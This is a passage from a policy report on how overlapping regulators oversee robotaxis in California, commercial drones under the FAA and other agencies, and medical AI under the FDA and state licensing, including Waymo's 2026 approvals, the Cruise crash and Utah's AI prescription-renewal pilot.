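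Companies apply to the CPUC by "advice letter", a written filing that others may protest. The commissioners themselves vote on a company's first application to run a paid driverless service. Later changes to the safety plan go to staff, who decide only whether the plan meets the requirements the commission has already set.

### Waymo's expansion in 2025 and 2026

On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's domain, adding San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state. It also approved a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo filed its updated safety plan with the CPUC on 28 January 2026, and CPUC staff approved it on 14 August. Waymo could begin charging for rides in the new areas that day, 266 days after the DMV's approval.

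Waymo had made three earlier filings:

| Filing | New area | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from DMV approval to filing | Days from filing to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Original service, not an expansion | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | – | 241 |
| 2 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 8 | 42 |
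| 3 | More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 68 | 198 |

The first filing took a long time because the commission had to vote on it. Staff handled the next three, but the fourth took them about four times as long as the second or third. Waymo also took longer to file its plans after the DMV's approval, 68 days compared with nine or fewer for its earlier expansions.

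The 198 days at the CPUC include long stretches with little visible activity. Staff had the plan for 93 days before they asked Waymo for more information on 1 May. Waymo replied in two weeks, and the new protest period ended on 28 May without a protest. The CPUC approved the plan 78 days later. In February, its *Status of All Advice Letters* had listed the filing as suspended for further staff review until 27 June at the latest.

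Staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. The cars that stalled in San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 had already drawn attention to disruptions. In March 2026, five weeks before the staff's questions, the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint with the CPUC about children riding alone in Waymo's cars. The approval letter does not connect the complaint to the questions.

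SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes the plans that Uber and Lyft gave the CPUC in 2016 for enforcing their own bans on unaccompanied minors. Both companies relied partly on the driver, who could ask a young-looking passenger's age and cancel the ride. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to do this. The company told the CPUC that it relies on age requirements for account holders, detection inside the car and penalties for customers who break its terms. A review of how well the car drives would not need to cover these measures.

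It is hard to say how much the wait delayed Waymo. In November 2025 the company expected to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, so the August approval may have set it back by a month or two. Waymo also does its own validation before it removes the driver in a new area, as its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) explains, and some of that work could go on during the CPUC's review. After the approval, Waymo said it would expand gradually and prepare for San Diego first (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The CPUC's review therefore probably did not delay service in Sacramento or most of the other new areas.

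### San Diego's trolley tracks

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs buses and a light rail network, the trolley, and regulates taxis. It protested against Waymo's fourth filing. MTS feared that stalled cars would block streets or trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut as an example. It also argued that robotaxis would harm the taxi industry, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service came to them. Its taxi advisory committee sent a second protest, about drivers' jobs. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support of Waymo, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups for blind people.

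CPUC staff ruled both protests out of scope. Under the commission's rules, protesters can point to errors in a filing or to a breach of the law, but they cannot reopen a policy the commission has settled. Staff wrote that the DMV was responsible for the safety of the cars on the road. They directed the argument about local control to a separate rulemaking, in which the CPUC is revising its requirements for robotaxis.

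The DMV had the power to address the trolley-track hazard. It can refuse to approve an area, and since April 2026 it has had express authority to limit where a company's cars go. But it had approved San Diego a month before the San Francisco power cut, so its review was over by the time MTS could cite the power cut as evidence. The CPUC was still reviewing Waymo but had no authority over the hazard. The DMV could have revisited the question, so any gap was in information or willingness to act rather than in legal power. The CPUC's letter names the DMV as the responsible agency but doesn't mention referring the protest to it.

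The CPUC was looking into stalled cars at the time, in a different proceeding. In January 2026 a CPUC judge asked companies and public bodies how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services, according to comments that San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), filed in the rulemaking. California has since adopted a penalty for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Neither measure was aimed at delays to trolley passengers.

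Cities lack control over robotaxis because the state decided not to give it to them. In 2020 they asked the CPUC to require local approval, and it refused, saying this would "create a patchwork of local regulations". The effect of robotaxis on taxis is closer to a true regulatory gap, because MTS regulates taxis and the CPUC regulates robotaxis, so each deals with only one side of the competition. The CPUC could consider both sides in its rulemaking, but so far it has lacked the will to do so.

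On 14 September 2026, a month after the approval, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution does not bind either agency. In October, local officials elsewhere joined ride-hail drivers in pressing the CPUC for the same thing (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). San Diego's transport officials repeated the demand in November, after an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

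### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to expand its paid service. Waymo received its first such permission the same day. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

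The crash itself was public knowledge by the next morning, but the dragging was not. Cruise dealt separately with each regulator:

- **The DMV** met Cruise on 3 October. In its suspension order, it wrote that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing.
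- **The CPUC** heard about the crash from Cruise by telephone on 3 October, with no mention of the dragging. It received the full video on 19 October, after a written request for information. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 in 2024 to settle the case.
- **NHTSA** received written crash reports, the first of them on 3 October, that left out the dragging. Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November it also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the agency a false report.

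Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown officials the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that Cruise's staff had decided to rely on the video to show what happened and had not pointed out the dragging.

Both state agencies had approved Cruise's service in advance, and neither approval prevented the fault. Having several regulators still helped, because Cruise had to give its account to more than one agency. When two of them discussed what Cruise had said, the DMV learned of the dragging, which it had not been told about. Had the DMV been the only regulator, it might have taken longer to find out.

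The DMV's suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads three weeks after the crash. It also ended the paid service, because the CPUC's permission depends on a DMV permit. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. The penalties from the CPUC and NHTSA came months after the cars had stopped running, and were for what Cruise had failed to report. Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

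### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The DMV's next major intervention was much narrower. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California's freeways but let the rest of the service continue. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot continue driverless freeway trips by classifying them as tests. It may still test there with a trained specialist in the car.

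Two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area happened just before the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

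Those earlier corrections involved the federal regulator. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of the same problem. In June it filed a recall report with NHTSA describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year. The fault continued after the recall, as it had with the stopped school buses in Texas. In this case, though, a state agency could withdraw permission for the one kind of road where the cars kept failing.

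The CPUC had approved Waymo's expansion in August, between the recall and the DMV's order. The domain it relied on included freeways, at all speed limits and times of day. CPUC staff took that domain as given and reviewed the plan for passengers, so this second approval offered no protection against a car that misreads a construction zone.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that the episodes were largely isolated. It has also claimed that its driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of whether the cars can recognise a closed lane at freeway speed. A fleet with a good overall record can still have one dangerous fault, which is a good reason to restrict it on only one type of road.

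The DMV's order has no force outside California, but Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. A fault in shared software would probably affect cars in other states too, and a crash in Phoenix after California's finding would have been hard to defend. Riders in Arizona, Florida and Texas therefore benefited from California's check, but only because Waymo chose to act on it there.

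The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has not set a date for a decision. A single agency was able to stop the paid freeway service, although Waymo had needed the consent of two agencies to start it.

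### Tesla's ride service

Tesla carries paying passengers in the Bay Area under the CPUC's ordinary charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds. It has none of the CPUC's four autonomous vehicle permits, and every car has a human safety driver. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports that this was still the case in early December 2026. The article is labeled as AI-generated from public information, so it is weaker evidence than a CPUC record.

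Tesla can do this because of how California defines an autonomous vehicle. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal for new robotaxi rules, quotes the definition, under which the vehicle must be able to perform the driving task without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Someone in the driver's seat has to supervise Tesla's software, so legally that person is driving and Tesla is running an ordinary hired-car service.

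Tesla holds a permit to carry passengers but not the permits for a car that drives itself. This leaves no gap in authority, since the driver needs a licence and the CPUC regulates the company. But neither agency has to approve the software before the car carries the public, even if the software does most of the steering. The safeguard is the driver's attention, and the fatal Level 2 crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated suggest that it can fail.

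The rules for serving airports depend on which permit a company holds. In October 2025, San José's airport gave Tesla permission to pick up passengers, and the CPUC's restrictions on driverless cars at airports did not apply to it. In December 2026, the CPUC stopped requiring companies with the relevant autonomous permit to get its further approval for airport service. They now need the airport's consent and must notify the CPUC by email. Tesla will not benefit from this change until it obtains an autonomous permit.

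Tesla can run its robotaxis without a driver in Nevada, but it has to keep one in California. In August 2026 Nevada's transportation authority approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to sell rides in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first twelve months and the others up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026)). The companies need separate permission from the county's aviation department to serve the airport.

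### What the second consent added

The DMV and the CPUC must both approve a robotaxi service, but they check different things. By Camacho and Glicksman's stricter test, they hardly overlap. The CPUC's review covered issues that a driving regulator might never have raised, above all how a driverless car keeps out a child travelling alone. But CPUC staff had to accept the DMV's judgement on road safety, so their review could not catch a mistake by the DMV.

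Critics of California's system focus on delay. In the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, Steven Greenhut calls the state's permitting notoriously slow and bureaucratic, though he treats the August approval as progress. Waymo's record supports part of this complaint. Staff handled two expansions in under eight weeks each, so a second consent need not take long, and it is unclear why the fourth took 78 days after the last protest period closed. But 68 of the 266 days passed before Waymo filed anything.

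Some of the work was duplicated. Zoox's robotaxi has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, so the company needed exemptions from the CPUC's 19-point vehicle inspection, which covers that equipment, as well as the exemptions it sought from federal standards. The *Track 1A* proposal, which Commissioner Matthew Baker published in September 2026, would end the need for these CPUC exemptions where state and federal law do not require the equipment. It would also let staff grant several routine exemptions that now need a commission order.

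The DMV was responsible for both hazards that the two consents missed, blocked trolley tracks and closed freeway lanes. It gave its approvals before the evidence of these problems emerged. The power cut happened a month after it had approved San Diego, and the worst of the freeway incidents came after Waymo had begun carrying the public on freeways. More scrutiny by the CPUC before launch would not have changed that. The DMV's power to restrict a permit made a difference once driving on public roads had revealed the cars' limits.

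## Drones: a national airspace regulator and the powers it does not hold

Drones have a stronger national regulator than driverless cars do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation, approves aircraft, certifies pilots and writes air traffic rules. On American roads, NHTSA, the states and the police divide the equivalent jobs. Drones are therefore a good test of whether one strong regulator eliminates gaps and conflicts.

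### What the FAA controls

Congress has directed the FAA to regulate the national airspace so that aircraft use it safely and efficiently, and to make rules that protect people and property on the ground. The FAA considers itself responsible for airspace from the ground up, including where a drone flies ten feet above a garden. It had more than a million drones registered in December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

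Most commercial drones fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules, which took effect in 2016 and cover drones weighing less than 55 pounds. The pilot must pass a written test, keep the drone in sight, and generally stay below 400 feet. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, most operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual range.

Drones avoid the main problem with driverless cars because one agency, the FAA, regulates both the aircraft and the pilot. When software takes over from the pilot, the FAA is still responsible for how well the drone flies. It can also withhold permission in advance, which NHTSA generally cannot do.

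### Powers that other bodies hold

The FAA has authority over drone flight. Congress and the courts have left several other public concerns about drones to other bodies.

| Matter | Who is responsible | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment and spectrum | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Authorises radio equipment before sale, licenses spectrum and enforces the ban on jamming |
| Security vetting | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Checks the backgrounds of people who apply for pilot certificates |
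| Disabling a drone | Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy | Detect, seize, jam or destroy drones that threaten certain sites and operations |
| Land use, trespass and privacy | States, cities and state courts | Zoning, civil claims and criminal law |

The FCC has power over almost every drone because almost every drone depends on a radio link. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation they need for sale, although people could still buy and fly models that the FCC had already authorised. A new foreign drone could therefore meet every FAA safety requirement and still be barred from the American market.

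The FAA can fine a reckless operator or revoke a pilot's certificate, but it has no general power to bring a drone down. A drone is legally an aircraft, so destroying one is a federal crime, and jamming its signal breaks communications law. Congress has made exceptions for the four departments in the table. Senator Maria Cantwell explains in a March 2026 letter that each of them must coordinate with the FAA, because counter-drone equipment can endanger other aircraft (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

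The law of trespass is less settled. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military planes flying low over a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that landowners control the air immediately above their land, at least as much of it as they can occupy or use. It did not say how high that control extends. Planes seldom fly low enough for the question to matter, but delivery drones do when they descend into people's gardens.

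### Singer v. City of Newton

Cities have tried to use their control over land to control drones. The best-known test of how far they can go is *Singer v. City of Newton*, which a federal court in Massachusetts decided in September 2017. Michael Singer, a doctor who lived in Newton and held an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four parts of an ordinance that the city had adopted the previous December. Judge William Young struck down all four:

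- **Registration.** Owners had to register their drones with the city clerk. The FAA had made clear that it alone would register drones.
- **Private land.** Nobody could fly a drone below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission.
- **City land.** Nobody could fly a drone over city property at any height without the city's permission.
- **Line of sight.** Nobody could fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. The FAA has its own rule on this and can waive it, whereas the city's ban had no such exception.

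Young found that Newton's two bans on flying over land had to be read together. One covered drones below 400 feet over private land, and the other covered drones at any height over city land. Because FAA rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, the bans left almost nowhere in the city to fly without someone's permission. Congress had told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, and Young held that a near-total ban would defeat that aim.

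But the judge rejected Singer's broader argument that federal law leaves no room for any local rules on drones. The FAA had told states and cities that they could legislate on matters like land use and privacy. Federal law preempted the four provisions Singer challenged because of how they affected flight, and Newton was free to redraft them. The rest of the ordinance stayed in force because Singer had not challenged it.

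Newton said it was trying to protect residents' privacy, so the case suggests that a good local purpose is not enough to save a local drone rule. A city's privacy rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it regulates what people do with a drone's camera rather than where they fly the drone.

Even some limits on flight can survive. Texas bars drones from flying low over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as power plants, with some exceptions. Press photographers challenged the law, but in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023) a federal appeals court upheld it, finding that federal law allows for such state rules. Unlike Newton's ban, the Texas law leaves most of the sky open. Neither court's ruling binds the other, and no appeals court reviewed *Singer*, so the limit of local power remains uncertain. In California, the state rather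 than the federal government has refused cities the control they want over robotaxis.

### Privacy: a gap the regulator chose to leave

In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, and more than a hundred other organisations and experts petitioned the FAA to write privacy rules for drones. Congress had just ordered the FAA to plan for civilian drones, and EPIC argued that a comprehensive plan had to address surveillance. A drone can carry a camera over a fence cheaply and quietly, and the FAA was the only body already deciding who could fly one.

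The FAA turned down the petition in 2014. EPIC sued, and in 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, dismissed the case because EPIC had challenged the refusal too late and the FAA's proposed drone rules before they were final. When the FAA issued Part 107 a month later, it again left out privacy, saying that its job was safety and that it had never regulated cameras unrelated to safe flight.

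EPIC sued again, and in June 2018 the same court dismissed that case too, because EPIC had not shown that the rule was likely to harm any of its members. A federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered or is likely to suffer harm, a requirement called standing. The court therefore never decided whether Congress had required the FAA to address privacy.

The FAA had the information it needed to see the problem but lacked the will to act, and it defended its choice partly by taking a narrow view of its own power. The Environmental Protection Agency once did much the same with greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court ruled on the agency's authority in that case, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) never got such a ruling on the FAA's.

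The FAA had a reasonable argument for declining to regulate drone privacy. Its staff are experts in aircraft, not privacy, and a drone-only privacy rule would treat a photograph taken from a drone differently from the same photograph taken from a rooftop. But the agency could still have used its power over permits, for example by requiring commercial operators to publish what they record and how long they keep it.

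Several other bodies now cover parts of drone privacy. In 2018 Congress made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial drone operator to break its own privacy policy, so the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can take action. California lets people sue someone who flies a drone into the airspace over their land to record their private life. Florida generally requires police to get a warrant before they gather evidence with a drone.

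These laws mostly deal with broken promises, deliberate spying and police searches. Suppose a delivery drone films a family's garden while looking for a place to lower a parcel next door. The FAA doesn't regulate the recording. The trade commission has a clear case only if the firm broke a promise. Laws against deliberate spying don't apply because the firm wasn't trying to spy on anyone. Unless the state has a broader privacy law, there may be no regulator with clear power to act.

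### Flights beyond the operator's sight

It is hard to run a drone delivery business if a person has to watch each drone. On 7 August 2025 the FAA and the TSA proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the intended uses.

The rule is late. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and the FAA took almost a year longer. An executive order then set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule, which the FAA also missed, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA's 2024 funding law gave the agency 16 months from the proposal to finish, or until 7 December 2026. It missed that date too, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

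By then the FAA had finished its own draft. Although the agency has nearly complete authority over the airspace, it needs another body's consent to change its rules. It sent the final rule on 10 July to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, and the office had still not cleared it five months later. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the rule's contents were not yet public.

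The most disputed provision of the proposed Part 108 rule concerns right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the proposal would require planes and helicopters that don't broadcast their position electronically to yield to Part 108 drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

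The same agency regulates both sides of this dispute. Pilots of old light aircraft want to keep flying without new equipment, and delivery firms want to fly drones that don't have to detect planes that broadcast no signal. The agency can settle the dispute, but having a single regulator doesn't make the decision easier and so far hasn't made it quicker.

### What a delivery firm needs before its first flight

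Until Part 108 takes effect, a firm that wants to deliver other people's goods beyond the operator's sight needs an air carrier certificate of the kind that small charter airlines hold. It cannot rely on a Part 107 waiver, because the FAA doesn't waive the line-of-sight rule for firms that carry other people's property for pay. The firm or its suppliers must obtain these consents, some of them at the same time:

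1. **Radio equipment.** The FCC authorises the drone's radio, usually at the manufacturer's request. The operator also needs a licence if it uses spectrum that requires one.
2. **Registration.** The FAA enters each drone on its register of aircraft.
3. **Design.** The FAA certifies the drone's design or grants an exemption from the rules that would otherwise require certification. Many of those rules assume that there is a pilot on board.
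4. **Pilots.** The FAA certifies the people responsible for the flights, after the TSA has vetted them.
5. **Economic authority.** The Department of Transportation decides whether the firm may operate as an air carrier, which involves checks on its ownership and insurance.
6. **Air carrier certificate.** The FAA reviews the firm's manuals and training, and its inspectors watch demonstration flights.
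7. **Operating area.** The FAA authorises flights in a particular area after considering the effects on the environment, such as noise. FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* deals with this stage and how the public can take part.
8. **Launch site.** The landowner has to agree, and the city may require zoning approval or a building permit.

Approval is still concurrent, but the FAA gives five of these eight consents. The FAA's administrator can settle a disagreement between its noise experts and its flight inspectors, but nobody has the same authority over both the FAA and a city's planning department. After *Singer*, a city could not ban the flights, but it might keep them out of range by refusing a launch site.

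As proposed, Part 108 would simplify the steps the FAA controls. Smaller operators would need a permit and larger ones a certificate. For package delivery, the threshold would be 100 drones in operation. The manufacturer's declaration that a drone meets FAA-accepted standards would replace the design certificate or exemption. The people overseeing flights would not need pilot certificates, but the TSA would vet key staff. The FAA would still have to approve the operating area, and firms would still need the FCC's authorisation and a lawful place to launch from.

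### El Paso, February 2026

The most serious conflict over American drones arose between federal agencies. It concerned a laser for shooting drones down.

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used a high-energy laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had lent CBP the weapon. Ding (2026) reports in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* that the FAA received no advance notice of its use.

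The FAA did know about the laser itself. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the Pentagon and the FAA had exchanged technical data for more than 14 months. But the FAA had not finished its safety review. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) wrote to three government watchdogs that the FAA said the Pentagon had not given it the data it needed.

Late on 10 February the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people. It lifted the order after about eight hours, when the White House intervened (Shepardson, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, 2026). By then airlines had cancelled 14 flights, and some medical evacuation flights had changed course (Kim, Finley and colleagues, *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, 2026). The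 FAA had not notified Congress, local leaders or the airport beforehand (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, *Rep. Gabe Vasquez Presses Defense Officials for Answers and Accountability*, 2026).

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy at first said that the agencies had closed the airspace to halt an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. But according to Cantwell's letter, leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures in how they had worked together in a classified briefing on 4 March. Bloomberg Government's *DOT's Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown* (2026) reports that Duffy answered "No" when a reporter asked whether closing the airspace had been a mistake.

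The agencies and their critics disagreed about the word "coordinate" in the law. Ditlevson argued that the Pentagon had to coordinate with the FAA but did not need its approval. Duckworth replied that the same statute requires the two agencies to assess the risk to airspace before anyone uses the power. Cantwell thought that the use of the laser had probably broken the law. If Ditlevson is right, both agencies acted within their powers, but the FAA could not veto the laser and could protect passengers only by grounding flights near it.

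A second incident followed about two weeks later near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso, when the military used the laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. CBP had not told the military it was flying there, and a telephone call could have prevented the loss. The FAA closed more airspace, though OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the closure did not affect commercial flights. The drone was lost because of missing information, whereas the FAA's dispute with the Pentagon was about power.

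### What the agencies changed

The Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser together in New Mexico in March. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that its completed safety assessment had found no increased risk to the flying public, and that the two agencies had signed an agreement on the laser's use. They finished in two months what they had failed to finish in the previous 14, which suggests that the technical questions were not the main obstacle.

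The military then resumed using the laser. In late August it shot down three drones over two days, believing that cartels were operating them (Lawrence, 2026, *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year*). By early September the total had reached 11 in less than two weeks, military officials told CBS News.

On 9 November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed a wider agreement on counter-drone equipment but did not publish the text. According to their press release, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, the FAA will quickly review proposed systems and supply data on any unsafe conditions, along with ways to reduce the risk. If the FAA is still not satisfied, it can take its own protective measures, "including restricting airspace".

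The FAA's review is meant to come before anyone deploys a new system, which should make another closure like the one in El Paso less likely. But the release does not give the FAA a veto. If the agencies disagree again, the FAA's last resort will be to close the airspace, as it did in February.

More agencies will soon need to coordinate. In its defence act for 2026, Congress extended some counter-drone powers to state and local authorities and told the departments of Justice and Homeland Security to write rules for training and certifying the people who use them. Cantwell questioned whether the federal government was ready to work with local forces when its own agencies had failed to warn one another. A police department that jams a drone over a stadium will be making a decision about the national airspace, and the FAA will need timely notice of it.

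## Medical AI: approving a device and licensing the practice of medicine

The United States divides authority over medicine much as it does over roads. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, regulates medical devices, and the states license the people who practise medicine. Software that diagnoses an illness or writes a prescription is a product that does a doctor's work, so it can come under both federal and state authority.

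### The device and the practitioner

Under federal law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can be a device by itself, and its intended use matters more than its code. For example, the FDA normally doesn't regulate an app for logging meals, but it does regulate one that calculates insulin doses.

The FDA can require medical devices to be reviewed before they are sold, a power NHTSA lacks over cars. Most low-risk devices can go on sale without this review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, normally based on clinical evidence.

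States check doctors' training and examination results, discipline them, and prosecute people who practise without a licence. The FDA does not supervise how doctors treat patients, and a doctor may use an approved device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed. Federal law lets pharmacists dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law", and state law determines who is licensed.

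### When software that advises a doctor is not a device

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other sensing equipment, such as a heart monitor.
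2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to decide about an individual patient.

The third and fourth conditions rely on the doctor to notice when the software is wrong. The exclusion therefore shifts responsibility for this software from the federal device regulator to a profession that the states license and oversee.

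The FDA revised its guidance on the test on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, even where only one made sense. Now it will exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means that the FDA still considers the product a device but chooses not to enforce the rules, and it could start enforcing them without a new law. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

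The FDA kept its restriction on software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to check the software's reasoning. The agency did not specifically address AI or announce a new policy for tools that advise patients directly.

### Three products

Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, so it is a device even if a radiologist checks every result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA has already judged software that does part of a doctor's job, and could do so because the task was narrow and specialists could establish the right answer for each of the about 900 patients in the main trial.

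A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis may qualify for the exclusion if it advises doctors and shows its sources. If it advises patients, it fails the third condition. Failing that condition does not automatically make it a device, because it must also fit the basic definition, and a developer can describe its product as general health information.

An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. People already use them heavily. Doctronic, whose free chatbot discusses users' symptoms, had handled more than 14 million chats when it applied to work with the state of Utah. The FDA has the power to regulate a chatbot if its developer intends it to diagnose patients, but the agency lacks the will to do so.

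A system that prescribes is the furthest from decision support. It sends an order to a pharmacist, and if no doctor reviews the order, it fails the third and fourth conditions. If a doctor approves every order, the system looks more like an adviser. The same software might be outside the FDA's authority at the start of a trial and inside it once doctors stop approving each order. Prescribing also raises a problem under state licensing law, because software has no licence to practise medicine.

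### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a field can together suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed such an agreement with Doctronic, which wanted its AI to renew prescriptions.

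Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division agreed not to enforce the state's ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these prescription renewals, and not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on them. Patients kept their right to sue. Federal law still applied, and Doctronic was responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needed.

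A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label on their current medicine. The system compares the label with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pilot initially covered 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

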